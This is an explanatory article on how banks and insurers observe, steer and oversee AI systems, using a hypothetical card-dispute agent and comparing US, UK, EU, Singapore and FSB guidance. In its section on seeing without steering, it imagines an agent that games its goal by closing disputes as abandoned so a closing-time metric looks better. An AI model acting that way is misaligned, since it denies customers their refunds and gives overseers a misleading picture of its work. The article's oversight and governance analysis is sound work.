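# Observability, controllability and human oversight of AI systems in financial firms

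## What it means for a firm to see, steer and oversee an AI system

Banks, insurers, brokers and asset managers use artificial intelligence (AI) to score loan applicants, flag fraud, process insurance claims and answer customers. Some now let it carry out entire tasks from start to finish. The firm remains accountable for the result, so its people must be able to see what the system is doing, steer it, and step in when it goes wrong. Observability is the extent to which people can tell what a system is doing, and why, from its outputs and records. Controllability is the extent to which people can change, limit, reverse or stop what a system does, in time to matter. Human oversight means having people with the ability, authority and incentive to judge an AI system's work and intervene in it.

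Financial firms have particular reasons to want observability, controllability and human oversight, though hospitals and tax offices could use them too. Most of the money these firms handle belongs to someone else, so an AI system's mistake can harm a depositor or policyholder who had no say in its use. Firms also owe people reasons for their decisions. A customer who is refused a loan may want to appeal, but can't do so effectively if nobody can reconstruct why the bank refused it.

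A firm also cannot transfer its liability to a machine. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published the consultation report *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) in June. It states that firms and individuals "retain ultimate accountability" even where machines do most of the active monitoring. The final version followed in October and also contains twelve practices, as Lai (2026) reported in *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*.

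### An agent that settles card disputes

A hypothetical bank uses an AI system to decide 10,000 disputed card payments a day. All figures for this bank are illustrative. A customer writes that a $40 payment was not theirs, or that the goods never came. The system reads the message, looks up the payment, checks the merchant's delivery record and the customer's earlier disputes, then either refunds the money or refuses and explains why in a letter.

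The bank or the merchant loses money when the system wrongly grants a refund, and the customer does when it wrongly refuses one. The volume of claims matters as much as the error rate. If claims arrive evenly around the clock, the system closes one about every nine seconds, so it makes about 400 more decisions for every hour a fault goes unnoticed.

### Predictive models, generative AI and agents

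How hard such a system is to see and steer depends on the type of model it uses. A predictive model turns a set of facts into a score or a category, such as the probability that a payment was fraudulent. Banks have used these models for years, and the FSB classifies them as "traditional AI", but they can still be opaque. In one of the FSB's examples, a retail lender tries a model that uses hundreds of features in complex combinations. It predicts somewhat better than the old model, but the lender cannot tell how it weighs the features or whether it might break consumer law. The lender brings in compliance experts, who drop some features found to correlate with characteristics that lenders are not allowed to use. It also plans to run the old model alongside the new one and compare the two.

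Steering a predictive model is the easier half. Its output is one number, and people choose the threshold at which something happens.

Generative AI produces text, code, images or other content, and is usually built on a large language model, which is trained on huge quantities of text. The vendor may understand the model no better than the customer does. In another of the FSB's examples, an insurer uses a language model to help its claims staff, and the vendor admits that it does not fully understand how the model gets from input to output. The insurer can have the model set out its reasoning, but the steps it writes down may differ from those that produced the answer, so the firm can hold a detailed record and still be wrong about what led to the answer. Checking the output is also harder, because there is no single correct summary or letter to compare it with.

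Control over a language model is also imprecise. The insurer's staff steer the model with instructions in ordinary language, which make a good answer more likely but don't guarantee one. The insurer therefore supplies its own documents for the model to draw on, limits initial use to a few claims adjustors, and sends no output directly to customers.

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools such as databases or payment systems. The FSB notes that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps and go wrong at any of them, and that some errors show up only in live use. When a language model supplies the plan, the agent's behaviour is also partly random, so it may repeat a step, do the steps in the wrong order, or act outside its job. People cannot watch all of this in real time once a firm runs agents at scale. By the time anyone reads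 about a mistake, the agent has already acted on it, for example by paying a wrong refund, so the firm cannot simply discard the error as it could a badly written paragraph.

The card-dispute system is an agent that contains the other two kinds of AI, a predictive model for the fraud score and a language model for reading claims and writing letters. It has the difficulties of both. It is also more exposed than the agent in the FSB's example, which its owner bars from all financial transactions until after more testing.

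### Where the two technical terms come from

"Observability" and "controllability" are terms from control theory, the mathematics of making systems such as aircraft and chemical plants behave as intended. Before about 1960, engineers mostly described a system by how its outputs respond to its inputs. Raginsky explains in *The State–Space Revolution in the Study of Complex Systems* that this approach could miss an instability inside the system, which feedback from the outputs could not then correct.

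In *On the General Theory of Control Systems* (1960), the engineer Rudolf Kalman described a machine by its state, the smallest set of numbers that someone needs now to predict what the machine will do next. For a car on a straight road, position and speed might be enough. People act on the state through inputs, such as the accelerator, and learn about it through outputs, such as the speedometer. They usually can't change or read every number directly, so Kalman asked how much of the state they could still control through the inputs and work out from the outputs.

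In his definition, a system is completely controllable if, from every state, some sequence of inputs can bring it to the desired resting point in a finite time. It is completely observable if one can work out its whole state from output readings taken over a finite time. Gilbert (1963) wrote that a system that is not observable has ways of behaving that nobody can detect from the available outputs.

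Kalman gave a test for each property in linear systems, where effects add up in proportion to their causes. A single push moves the state in some direction, and the direction of its effect can change with each later step. The controllability test uses as many of these successive directions as there are numbers in the state. If none of them is a mixture of the others, pushes at different times can combine to reach any state. For observability, each reading gives an equation about the unknown starting state, and the system passes if there are enough independent equations to solve for it. These are called rank tests because the rank is the number of independent directions or equations.

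### A worked case

Suppose that one dispute in a hundred at the invented bank ends in a refund that the customer should not have had, and that these refunds average $40. Call the wrong payouts per day x2. That makes x2 equal to 100 times $40, or $4,000. Call the running total of wrong payouts x1, less anything that the bank has got back. If nobody intervenes:

x1 (tomorrow) = x1 (today) + x2 (today)

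x2 (tomorrow) = x2 (today)

An auditor who can read only x1, the total, finds $20,000 on the fifth day and $24,000 on the sixth. One reading gives the total, and the difference between the two gives the daily figure of $4,000. The readings provide two independent equations for two unknowns, so the rank is two and the auditor can work out the whole state. An auditor who can read only x2, the daily figure, finds $4,000 every day. Her second equation repeats her first, so the rank stays at one and she can't tell whether the total is $20,000 or $2 million.

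The first auditor needs to know about every recovery. Kalman's definition of observability assumes that no outside input acts on the system during observation. If a collections team recovers $4,000 a day without recording it, x1 stays constant, and she will wrongly conclude that the agent has stopped making mistakes.

That collections team is also the simplest example of partial control. It can lower x1 by recovering money, but a day later the effect is still only in x1, so the rank is one. The team could hold the total at zero for years while the agent kept wrongly paying out $4,000 a day. Someone who can correct the agent changes x2, and because x2 feeds x1, the change reaches x1 by the next day. That gives two independent directions, so this person can steer both numbers.

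This route can bring an existing total of $20,000 down to zero only if x2 goes negative for a while, meaning that the corrected agent recovers old wrong refunds faster than it makes new ones. If the correction only prevents new mistakes, x1 stops rising but doesn't fall, and the bank still needs the collections team.

So this small system is best measured downstream, where the effects accumulate, and controlled upstream, where they begin. This symmetry follows from Kalman's proof that swapping inputs and outputs and reversing the direction of time turns the test for controllability into the test for observability.

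### Where the analogy stops

All of this depends on equations that a bank does not have for its AI. Kalman wrote that "only fragmentary results" existed on which states people can control when a system is random or non-linear. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Automatic control theory* reports no known controllability criteria for non-linear systems up to 1977, when Hermann and Krener published a paper on controllability and observability in such systems. The theory has grown since, but it is still very hard to apply to a language model. The model's developers have its equations, in the sense that they have its code and parameters. But there are billions of parameters, their effects do not simply add up, the output usually involves chance, and nobody has found a parameter that represents wrong payouts per day.

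Kalman's fastest way of working out a system's hidden state was to run an exact copy of its equations alongside it and correct the copy whenever its predicted reading differed from the actual one. A bank that rents a model from a vendor usually cannot do this because it has no copy of the model that it can inspect.

The worked case also assumes the readings are available, but in practice getting them is probably the hardest part. A ledger shows refunds but not which ones were wrong. Somebody has to re-examine a sample of cases to find that out, so x1 is itself an estimate. Kalman's definition also requires only that control work in a finite time, which is far too lenient for a bank that makes 400 decisions an hour. There is therefore no rank test for the card-dispute agent. The two terms still raise the right questions, which are what people can work out from the records and what they can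 change soon enough, but the answers are matters of degree.

### Seeing without steering, and steering without seeing

Observability and controllability are separate properties, and having one is no evidence of having the other. That result does carry over, at least as a warning. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, proved that any linear system splits into four parts. Friedland's textbook chapter *Controllability and Observability* labels them by whether the input affects the part and whether the part is visible in the output. All four combinations can occur. Kalman's example is an electrical circuit with one coil and one capacitor, where an engineer sets the voltage and reads the current. One combination of the coil's magnetism and the capacitor's charge responds to the voltage but never shows in the current. The other shows in the current but does not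 respond to the voltage.

He also concluded that feeding inputs into a linear system and recording its outputs identifies only the part that is both controllable and observable. Two systems can therefore produce identical test results and still differ in their other parts, which probably matters to anyone testing a system from outside.

When a bank can see a fault in an AI system but cannot correct it, the problem often starts with a vendor. Suppose a vendor updates the language model behind a bank's refund agent overnight, and the rate of wrong refunds doubles. The bank's charts show the jump by lunchtime. Staff can switch the agent off, but they cannot restore the previous model. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record similar concerns among a group of firms, academics and officials, who were speaking for themselves and not setting policy. They noted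 that vendors make changes, often at short notice, and that firms may have little control over them. Some members also had doubts about kill switches, mechanisms by which people halt or restrict an AI system at once, because using one might impede payments as well as stop the faulty system. A bank may therefore refuse to use a kill switch even when it would stop the fault.

The opposite case, in which a firm can stop a system but can't see its errors, is harder to notice. Suppose the invented bank has an excellent off switch but monitors only its total refunds per day. Each day the agent wrongly refunds $4,000 and wrongly refuses another $4,000. The total is exactly what it should be, and the bank can't separate the two errors however many times it checks that figure. Some of the refused customers will complain, but others will give up, and nobody at the bank will have a reason to use the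 switch.

An AI agent can cause problems without malfunctioning. Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, describes agents that take unexpected actions to achieve the goal the bank assigned. These actions can be hard to spot in real time and can compound as the agent continues. The card-dispute agent, if instructed to close cases quickly, might ask customers for documents that few will bother to send, then close their cases as abandoned. It would have permission for every step, and the average closing time shown on the manager's screen would improve.

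### Why people are a separate requirement

Even with good records and a working switch, someone has to read the records and decide whether to use the switch. Kalman's controller is a formula that acts on every reading, whereas a person may fail to act because they are tired or worried about their bonus.

This is why the FSB says that meaningful oversight, as opposed to the tick-the-box kind, depends on "ability, authority, and incentive". An analyst on the bank's disputes desk has to know the card rules well enough to tell a bad refusal from a good one, and have time to read the case. She has to be allowed to pause refunds without first asking the manager whose targets depend on them. And if the bank pays her by the number of cases she clears, agreeing with the agent is the quickest way to earn more. The FSB suggests rewarding staff for the quality of their oversight decisions.

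Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, and a reviewer can have it even with perfect records in front of her. The FSB lists the belief that human involvement ensures effective oversight as a common misconception about AI. A separate question is whether a person should approve each decision or supervise from further off. Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that Bank of England and FSB executives put more weight on keeping overall accountability.

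### The words that supervisors use

Supervisors write about observability and controllability, but often in other words, so a compliance officer who searches their documents for those two terms may miss the relevant passages. The FSB's June glossary defines explainability, data drift, model risk and operational resilience, but neither of Kalman's terms. The FSB writes of monitoring, transparency, documentation and audit trails for seeing what a system does, and of overrides, boundaries, guardrails and kill switches for steering it. Members of the Bank of England's consortium likewise spoke of visibility, traceability and circuit breakers.

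It is hard to establish who inside financial firms uses the terms "observability" and "controllability". "Observability" is a common term in software engineering for the logs and other records that engineers use to find faults in running programs, so technology staff and their suppliers are the most likely to bring it into a bank. "Controllability" has no such everyday use. Vocabulary is loose across the whole subject. Alexander and Xiao (2026) complain in *An agentic bank?* that even claims of AI adoption rest on no clear definition.

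The supervisors' terms do not exactly match the engineers'. The FSB uses "human oversight" more broadly, to include the kill switch and the customer's right to appeal, both of which are means of control. "Explainability" is narrower than observability. The FSB defines it as the extent to which humans can understand how a system generates outputs from inputs. A bank can understand very little of how its agent does this and still hold a complete log of which databases the agent opened, what it paid, and to whom.

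## What supervisors ask for and who in the firm answers

Most of what supervisors have published about monitoring and controlling AI is guidance. The main exceptions are the European Union's AI Act and some older laws that apply to AI without mentioning it. A firm can be fined for breaking a law but usually not for departing from guidance, though an examiner, the official who inspects the firm for the supervisor, may ask why it did so. Where the invented bank operates determines which of these texts cover its dispute agent.

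### United States

For fifteen years the main American text was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks, issued in April 2011. It covered model risk management, which is how a firm lists, tests, approves and monitors the models it relies on. Banks were to keep an inventory of their models, have staff who did not build them validate them, compare predictions with outcomes, and review each model at least once a year. The central idea was "effective challenge", meaning criticism from informed, objective people who can get a model changed. The two agencies thought this depended on incentives, competence and influence, which is close to the FSB's "ability, authority, and incentive".

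SR 11-7 was only guidance, but many banks treated it as a requirement. In 2025 the OCC still had to tell small community banks that they did not need to validate their models every year.

On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with new guidance (SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve, Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC). According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the guidance still covers testing, validation, monitoring, governance and vendors' products, but the agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They define a model as a complex quantitative method that turns data into quantitative estimates, which excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and most software that follows fixed rules.

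The new guidance is explicitly not enforceable. In the OCC's version, non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says that non-compliance "alone" will not. The difference may be an accident of drafting, but the FDIC's wording more clearly leaves room to criticise a bank whose poor practice has led to some other problem.

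The agencies left generative AI and agents out of the guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving", but that does not exempt a bank from governing them. Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, a vendor's blog post, quotes the next sentence of the footnote, under which a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls for tools outside the guidance. In the dispute agent, the guidance covers the predictive model that scores a claim for fraud but not the language model that reads the score and pays the refund.

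The agencies also promised to issue a request for information (a public call for comment) on banks' use of generative and agentic AI "in the near future". They do not appear to have issued it by early December, more than seven months later.

In the meantime, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin of 4 November, introduced a framework for its examiners to assess how banks use what it calls "super intelligence". The OCC (2026) explains in a footnote to the framework that the term, taken from a recent executive order, covers everything the law previously called artificial intelligence, plus the "promise, potential" of the technology. The OCC considers the framework more applicable to generative AI and agents, since the April principles already apply to other models.

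Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the OCC's framework. Before launch, a bank may write down what an agent is for, which data and systems it can reach, what actions it can take, and when people should review or suspend it. Monitoring may cover average performance and rare events that could do serious harm. For more consequential or autonomous uses, the bank may test how it would contain a failure and keep operating. The law firm's summary includes the phrase "real time observability", so supervisors may be starting to use the engineers' term.

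Almost every verb in the OCC's framework is qualified by "may" or "could". According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. A bank would probably still be unwise to ignore the framework, because its examiner is using it.

The OCC's most useful suggestion in the framework is to judge a system's risk by the consequences of failure, how much agency the bank has handed over, and how closely people oversee the system, rather than by how sophisticated the technology is. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts. The dispute agent would rank high on this scale because it pays out money and refuses claims 10,000 times a day.

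Examiners had started asking about AI before they had any of this guidance. In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that AI had become a subject of routine bank examinations. Tolomia's *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (2026) reported that the questions cover governance, vendors and kill switches. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, and in September their umbrella group published its own set of questions, documents and risk tiers, which Pape describes in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). The federal bank guidance does not apply to American insurers and brokers, which answer to other supervisors.

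### United Kingdom

Britain has no AI-specific rules for finance and plans none. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how firms treat customers and behave in markets, reaffirmed this in June 2026, as Buzzacott's *AI in asset management* notes. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* supports this approach, in which regulators judge outcomes whatever technology produced them.

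The closest British equivalent to SR 11-7 is SS1/23, a supervisory statement from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. It has applied since May 2024 to banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. The PRA expects these firms to classify their models by risk, validate them independently, monitor their performance, and have procedures for restricting a model that performs badly. It also expects one senior manager to take overall responsibility for this work.

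Unlike the new American guidance, SS1/23 defines a model to include methods whose output is qualitative, so a language model that writes a refusal letter can fall within it. A supervisory statement is not a rule, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes SS1/23 as a live expectation "with enforcement bite". The PRA can use its general rules on risk management to act against a bank that disregards it.

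The Senior Managers and Certification Regime has the force of law. Regulators must approve the people in a firm's most senior posts, and each of these managers has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can take action against that manager, but only if it shows that they failed to take the steps a person in that position could reasonably have taken. Retail firms must also follow the Consumer Duty, which requires them to act to deliver good outcomes for customers and to monitor whether customers get them.

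In January 2026 the FCA launched the Mills Review to consider how AI might change retail finance and how the regulator should respond. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* reports that the senior managers regime and the Consumer Duty will stay as they are, though the law firm expects the FCA to clarify how they apply to autonomous AI. That clarification matters because it is very unclear what counts as a reasonable step for a manager whose AI agent makes thousands of decisions a day.

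The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October and updated on 1 December, gives examples of good practice and areas for improvement. The FCA drew them from its supervisory work, its contacts with industry, and schemes in which firms test AI with the regulator's help. The paper creates no new duties, but a firm can use the examples to judge what the FCA is likely to think of the firm's arrangements under existing duties.

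### European Union

The EU's AI Act is the only legally binding text here with detailed requirements for AI. Its strictest operating requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which Annex III lists by use. The two finance entries cover systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, except those used to detect financial fraud, and systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance.

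Three articles correspond roughly to observability, controllability and human oversight. Among them, Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. Article 14 requires its developer to design it so that people can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar.

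Article 26 of the Act sets out the duties of the deployer, the firm that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. It must monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to pose a risk to people's health, safety or rights, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. A bank can satisfy the monitoring duty by following the governance rules that financial law already imposes. A bank that builds its own credit-scoring system is both provider and deployer and must meet the obligations of both. Fines for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

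None of these three articles applies yet. They were due to take effect for credit and insurance systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and the Slovenian regulator AKOS's notice, *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. The amending law was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). A later date in August 2028 applies to AI built into regulated products such as machinery, and has little to do with banks.

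According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the delay allows time to write technical standards. A provider that follows the published standards will be presumed to meet the corresponding obligations. Firms must already take measures to support AI literacy among staff who work with these systems, so a European bank cannot put off training its reviewers until 2027.

A high-risk system already in service when the rules start to apply generally comes under them only if someone significantly changes its design. A lender that launches a credit-scoring model in November 2027 could therefore run it for some time without meeting Article 14, as long as it avoids major redesigns.

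The dispute agent probably isn't high-risk under the Act, because it decides whether to return a customer's money, not whether to lend or what an insurance policy costs. The exclusion for fraud detection also supports this reading. A bank could therefore have to meet the Act's detailed requirements for a model that scores a few hundred loan applicants a day, but not for an agent that decides 10,000 disputes.

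### Singapore and the Financial Stability Board

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, set the widest scope. Tan (2026), in *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector*, reports that the guidelines MAS issued on 7 October 2026 apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including generative AI and agents. In Singapore, they would cover the whole dispute agent, including both its predictive model and its language model.

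MAS is phasing the guidelines in. According to Digital Policy Alert, the parts on oversight and risk management systems apply from 7 October 2027, and those on AI life-cycle controls and firms' capabilities apply from 7 October 2028. A bank's board therefore has to have accountabilities and a risk framework in place a year before the detailed controls apply. This order is sensible because the framework determines which systems need the most control, but agents already in use stay under the bank's existing controls for up to two years.

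According to Fintech News Singapore, those controls in the draft of November 2025 include an accurate inventory of AI systems, an assessment of each use by impact, complexity and the firm's reliance on it, and human oversight, monitoring, testing and change management. MAS guidelines are not law, and breaching them is not an offence, but MAS can consider a firm's compliance when it judges how risky that firm is. MAS also plans to consult the industry in 2027 on whether agents need further guidance.

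The FSB's practices are the least binding of these texts and the broadest geographically. The FSB calls them a "menu" and does not intend them as an international standard. Of the twelve practices, the first four cover firm-wide governance, including who is responsible for what. The next six follow a single AI use from risk assessment to monitoring and human oversight, and the last two cover cyber risk and vendors. The FSB expects more of large, closely connected firms than of small ones, and more for critical uses than for minor ones.

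The FSB toughened its advice on agents between June and October. Under the final version, firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune, *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The FSB also dropped a recommendation to treat AI as "synthetic employees", and warned that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. Dropping the recommendation was a good change, because a manager who thinks of the dispute agent as a new colleague might assume that it will ask about an odd instruction when it may not.

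### The texts compared

| Text | Whom it covers | What it asks for | When it applies | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US model risk guidance (SR 26-2) | Mainly banks above $30 billion; not generative AI or agents | Testing, validation, monitoring, clear roles | Since 17 April 2026 | Guidance; not enforceable |
| OCC examiner framework | Examiners of OCC-supervised banks | Points to consider on permitted use, human review, monitoring and suspension | Since 4 November 2026 | Sets no expectations for banks |
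| UK SS1/23 | Banks and similar firms with approved capital models | Validation, monitoring, restrictions on weak models, a responsible senior manager | Since May 2024 | Supervisory expectation |
| UK senior managers regime | Most UK financial firms | Named individuals who take reasonable steps in their own area | In force | Law |
| FCA good-practice paper | Firms that the FCA supervises | Examples to learn from | Since October 2026 | No new duties |
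| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 14 and 26 | Providers and deployers of credit scoring and of life and health insurance pricing | Logs, a means to stop the system, competent overseers | From 2 December 2027 | Law, with fines |
| MAS guidelines | All financial institutions in Singapore; all AI | Board oversight, inventory, life-cycle controls | From October 2027 and October 2028 | Guidelines that inform supervision |
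| FSB sound practices | All types of financial institution, worldwide | Twelve practices, including approval triggers for agents | Final version October 2026 | Voluntary |

Trading algorithms have had their own rules for years, and separate guidance covers vendors. Both apply across the entries in this table. In the United States the vendor guidance is under revision, and the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) gives the public more time to respond.

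Although the texts differ in legal status, nearly all of them say a firm should know which systems it runs, rank them by the harm they could do, monitor them after launch, and make particular people responsible. They disagree mostly on which systems should be covered and what happens to a firm that does too little.

### Who answers inside the firm

Many financial firms organise these responsibilities as three lines of defence. The first line is the business that runs the system and benefits from it. The second is the risk and compliance staff, who set standards and check the first line's work. The third is internal audit, which examines whether the other two are doing their jobs. Firms separate the lines so that whoever gains from launching a system is not the only judge of whether it is safe.

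At the invented bank, the head of card disputes is the business owner, in the first line. She decided to use the agent, her budget pays for it, and she answers first for its mistakes. The Morrison Foerster summary uses the term "use-case owner", which is more precise than "model owner" because one language model might answer customers' questions in one department and refuse refunds in another. The engineers who maintain the model can't judge how much a wrong refusal harms a customer, so each use needs its own owner.

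Independent validators belong to the second line. They test the agent before launch and can block it or attach conditions, such as a maximum refund it may pay without approval. An agent makes their job harder because it may change after they test it. The OCC framework accounts for this by varying how often a system is checked, based on how fast it changes and whether it relies on a vendor's continuously updated model. In practice, validators are never fully independent, because they depend on the disputes team for data and explanations.

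Internal auditors report to the board's audit committee and do not re-decide disputes. They might take the last ten alerts about the agent and check how long each took to reach someone with the power to act, and whether that person acted.

The head of disputes answers to a senior manager, probably the chief operations officer in a large British bank. This manager can delegate running the agent but remains responsible for it. If it harms customers, she will need to show that she gave the job to a competent person, received useful reports and acted on them. The American guidance creates no comparable personal duty, though the OCC framework suggests that a bank may name accountable executives. Singapore has separate guidelines on the individual accountability of senior managers.

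The board decides how much risk the bank will take and makes sure that somebody is managing it. According to Tan, MAS's first expectation is that boards and senior management oversee AI risks with clear accountabilities and a stated risk appetite. For the dispute agent, a useful statement of risk appetite would be a number, such as the share of wrong refusals above which the bank stops the agent, because the head of disputes cannot act on a general statement like "We have a low appetite for AI risk".

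### One alert about the dispute agent

Suppose the bank's agent handles 100 claims an hour for undelivered goods and normally refuses 20 of them. (All figures for this bank are illustrative.) At 9:00 one morning, a delivery company changes the format of its tracking records. The agent starts to read "label printed" as "delivered" and refuses 50 claims an hour, the extra 30 by mistake.

An analyst on the disputes desk gets an alert at 11:00, when the agent has already wrongly refused 60 customers. She opens ten of the refusals and sees the same misread record in most of them. By 11:30 she knows what has happened, and the number of customers wrongly refused has risen to 75.

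The next step depends on what the bank has authorised her to do. Suppose she may pause one type of claim on her own judgement but may not switch off the whole agent. She pauses the claims about missing goods, sends them to human staff, and calls the head of disputes, who may switch the agent off. A deputy has the same power at night, because the agent works around the clock. The head of disputes finds that some other claims rely on the same tracking records and switches the agent off at noon.

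She then tells the chief operations officer, who decides whether the bank must inform its regulator. A risk manager in the second line can order a stop if the head of disputes hesitates. The disputes team reopens the 75 cases. A validator tests the correction before the agent restarts, because the people who want it back are under pressure from a growing queue.

At a bank that gets the same alert but has defined authority less clearly, the analyst emails her team leader, who asks the technology department, which wants to hear from the vendor. Nobody is sure who can interrupt a system that the operations committee approved, so they leave the question for the committee's meeting at 9:00 the next morning. By then the agent has wrongly refused 720 customers, nearly ten times as many as at the other bank. Everyone promptly passed the problem on to someone who seemed more senior. The two banks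 could have the same software and AI policies, and differ only in whether someone had written down who may stop the agent.

To find out whether a bank controls its AI agent, an examiner could start by asking the analyst what she is allowed to do. Her answer is probably better evidence than the bank's policy document.

### What the American exclusion leaves open

In the United States, the April guidance does not apply to the part of the system that misread the tracking record. Commentators disagree about whether that is a problem.

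On one view, the exclusion gives banks freedom to adapt. American Banker's June opinion article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that the agencies left these systems out because the technology is changing too fast for any fixed framework, not because governance doesn't apply to them. It adds that SR 11-7 was meant to protect banks from bad models, while its replacement recognises that not using models is a risk too. The argument has some merit, because annual reviews suit a credit model that changes once a year, but a bank required to apply them to an agent might end up documenting a version that no longer exists.

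Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have tools for ensuring that AI systems operate safely, even though the federal guidance did not set rules. Other laws also still apply. When an American customer disputes a debit-card payment, the bank must normally investigate within ten business days, or return the money provisionally while it takes longer. It must also explain a refusal in writing. These duties apply whether a clerk or an AI agent handles the claim.

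Another opinion article, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, complains of a gap in the guidance that leaves bankers to work out for themselves how to govern agents. It cites a finding by Gallagher Re and MIT that American lawsuits related to generative AI grew 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies leave significant gaps in cover. A rise that steep probably started from very few cases, so it is weak evidence about the scale of the harm, but it does suggest that courts may settle, after the event, questions that supervisors have left open.

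Some politicians want supervisors to do more. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general urged Congress in September to take the opposite approach from the federal agencies, which have excluded agents. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, because those policies could obstruct oversight of AI-enabled risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cites six people familiar with the matter who say regulators are increasing their efforts to contain the risks.

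The "freedom" reading is right that American banks must still govern their agents, and since November it has been harder to claim that they have no guidance. But the OCC framework covers only the banks that the OCC supervises, and it sets no standard that a bank could fail. In the case of the bank that needed until the next morning to stop its agent, an examiner could ask about the delay, and could act if the bank had broken consumer law or put its own soundness at risk. It is much less clear what she could have made the bank do if she had noticed the vague lines of authority a month earlier, before any customer lost money. This arrangement gives a well-run bank useful flexibility, but customers of a badly run bank may not be protected until something has gone wrong.

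## Recording and explaining what a system did

The analyst who paused the invented bank's dispute agent found the fault in half an hour because she could open ten refusals and see the delivery record behind each one. The bank had made this possible by listing the agent as a system in use, giving it a name and an owner, and keeping a searchable trace of each task. A trace is a time-ordered record of the steps the agent took, including inputs, tool calls and the result. The analyst could see from the traces what the agent had done. Explaining why it did so is harder, and the law sometimes entitles a customer to that explanation.

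### Knowing which systems exist

An AI inventory is a firm's list of its AI uses. The FSB suggests that an entry cover the model and why the firm chose it, approved and prohibited applications, data sources, known limitations, test findings and the people accountable. It also suggests listing the other systems each use depends on. At the invented bank, the head of disputes learned only at noon that other claims relied on the same tracking records. She could have looked this up at 11:30 if the inventory had listed those dependencies.

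Some large international banks keep their inventory of AI uses in dedicated software that also tracks approvals and unresolved issues, while some that use less AI keep it in a spreadsheet. A spreadsheet can work for a dozen uses if someone keeps it up to date. Leaving out minor uses can be risky because an agent with a trivial job may still have access to a lot of sensitive data.

An inventory also misses whatever nobody reports. Staff adopt AI tools without approval, a practice often called shadow AI. A disputes analyst might paste a customer's letter into a public chatbot to get a summary, or a supplier might add an AI feature to software the bank already uses. The toolkit that MAS published in March covers finding AI use as well as listing it, according to Rajah & Tann's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management Published*. Firms can search network traffic, expense claims and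 suppliers' release notes, but these searches identify tools without showing how they are used. A log of visits to a chatbot, for example, doesn't show whether the analyst was summarising a complaint or doing something personal. Firms would probably find more by asking staff and promising not to punish them for their answers.

### A name and an owner for each agent

Suppose the dispute agent shares a login with an older program that issues refunds overnight. The ledger shows a $40 payment made under that login, but nobody can tell which of the two programs made it. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates the country's media and digital sectors, therefore recommends a unique identity for each agent. Under its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), other systems should be able to verify that identity cryptographically. In practice, the agent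 signs its requests with a secret key that no other program holds.

IMDA also wants each identity tied to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. Naming a supervising agent leaves open who is responsible, so a bank should make sure the chain ends with a person. One central system should issue all identities, so the firm can count its agents and remove those it no longer needs. Records should also show whether an agent was acting independently or for a particular user. IMDA concedes that current identity systems work poorly when one agent serves several people with different permissions, or creates other agents to do part of its work.

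Some banks reuse one agent for several jobs. The FSB found that some of these banks record permitted uses and known risks for each agent as well as for each job, and that the more mature ones "certify" an agent for use within set boundaries. The agent's access rights can be tied to the same identity as these records.

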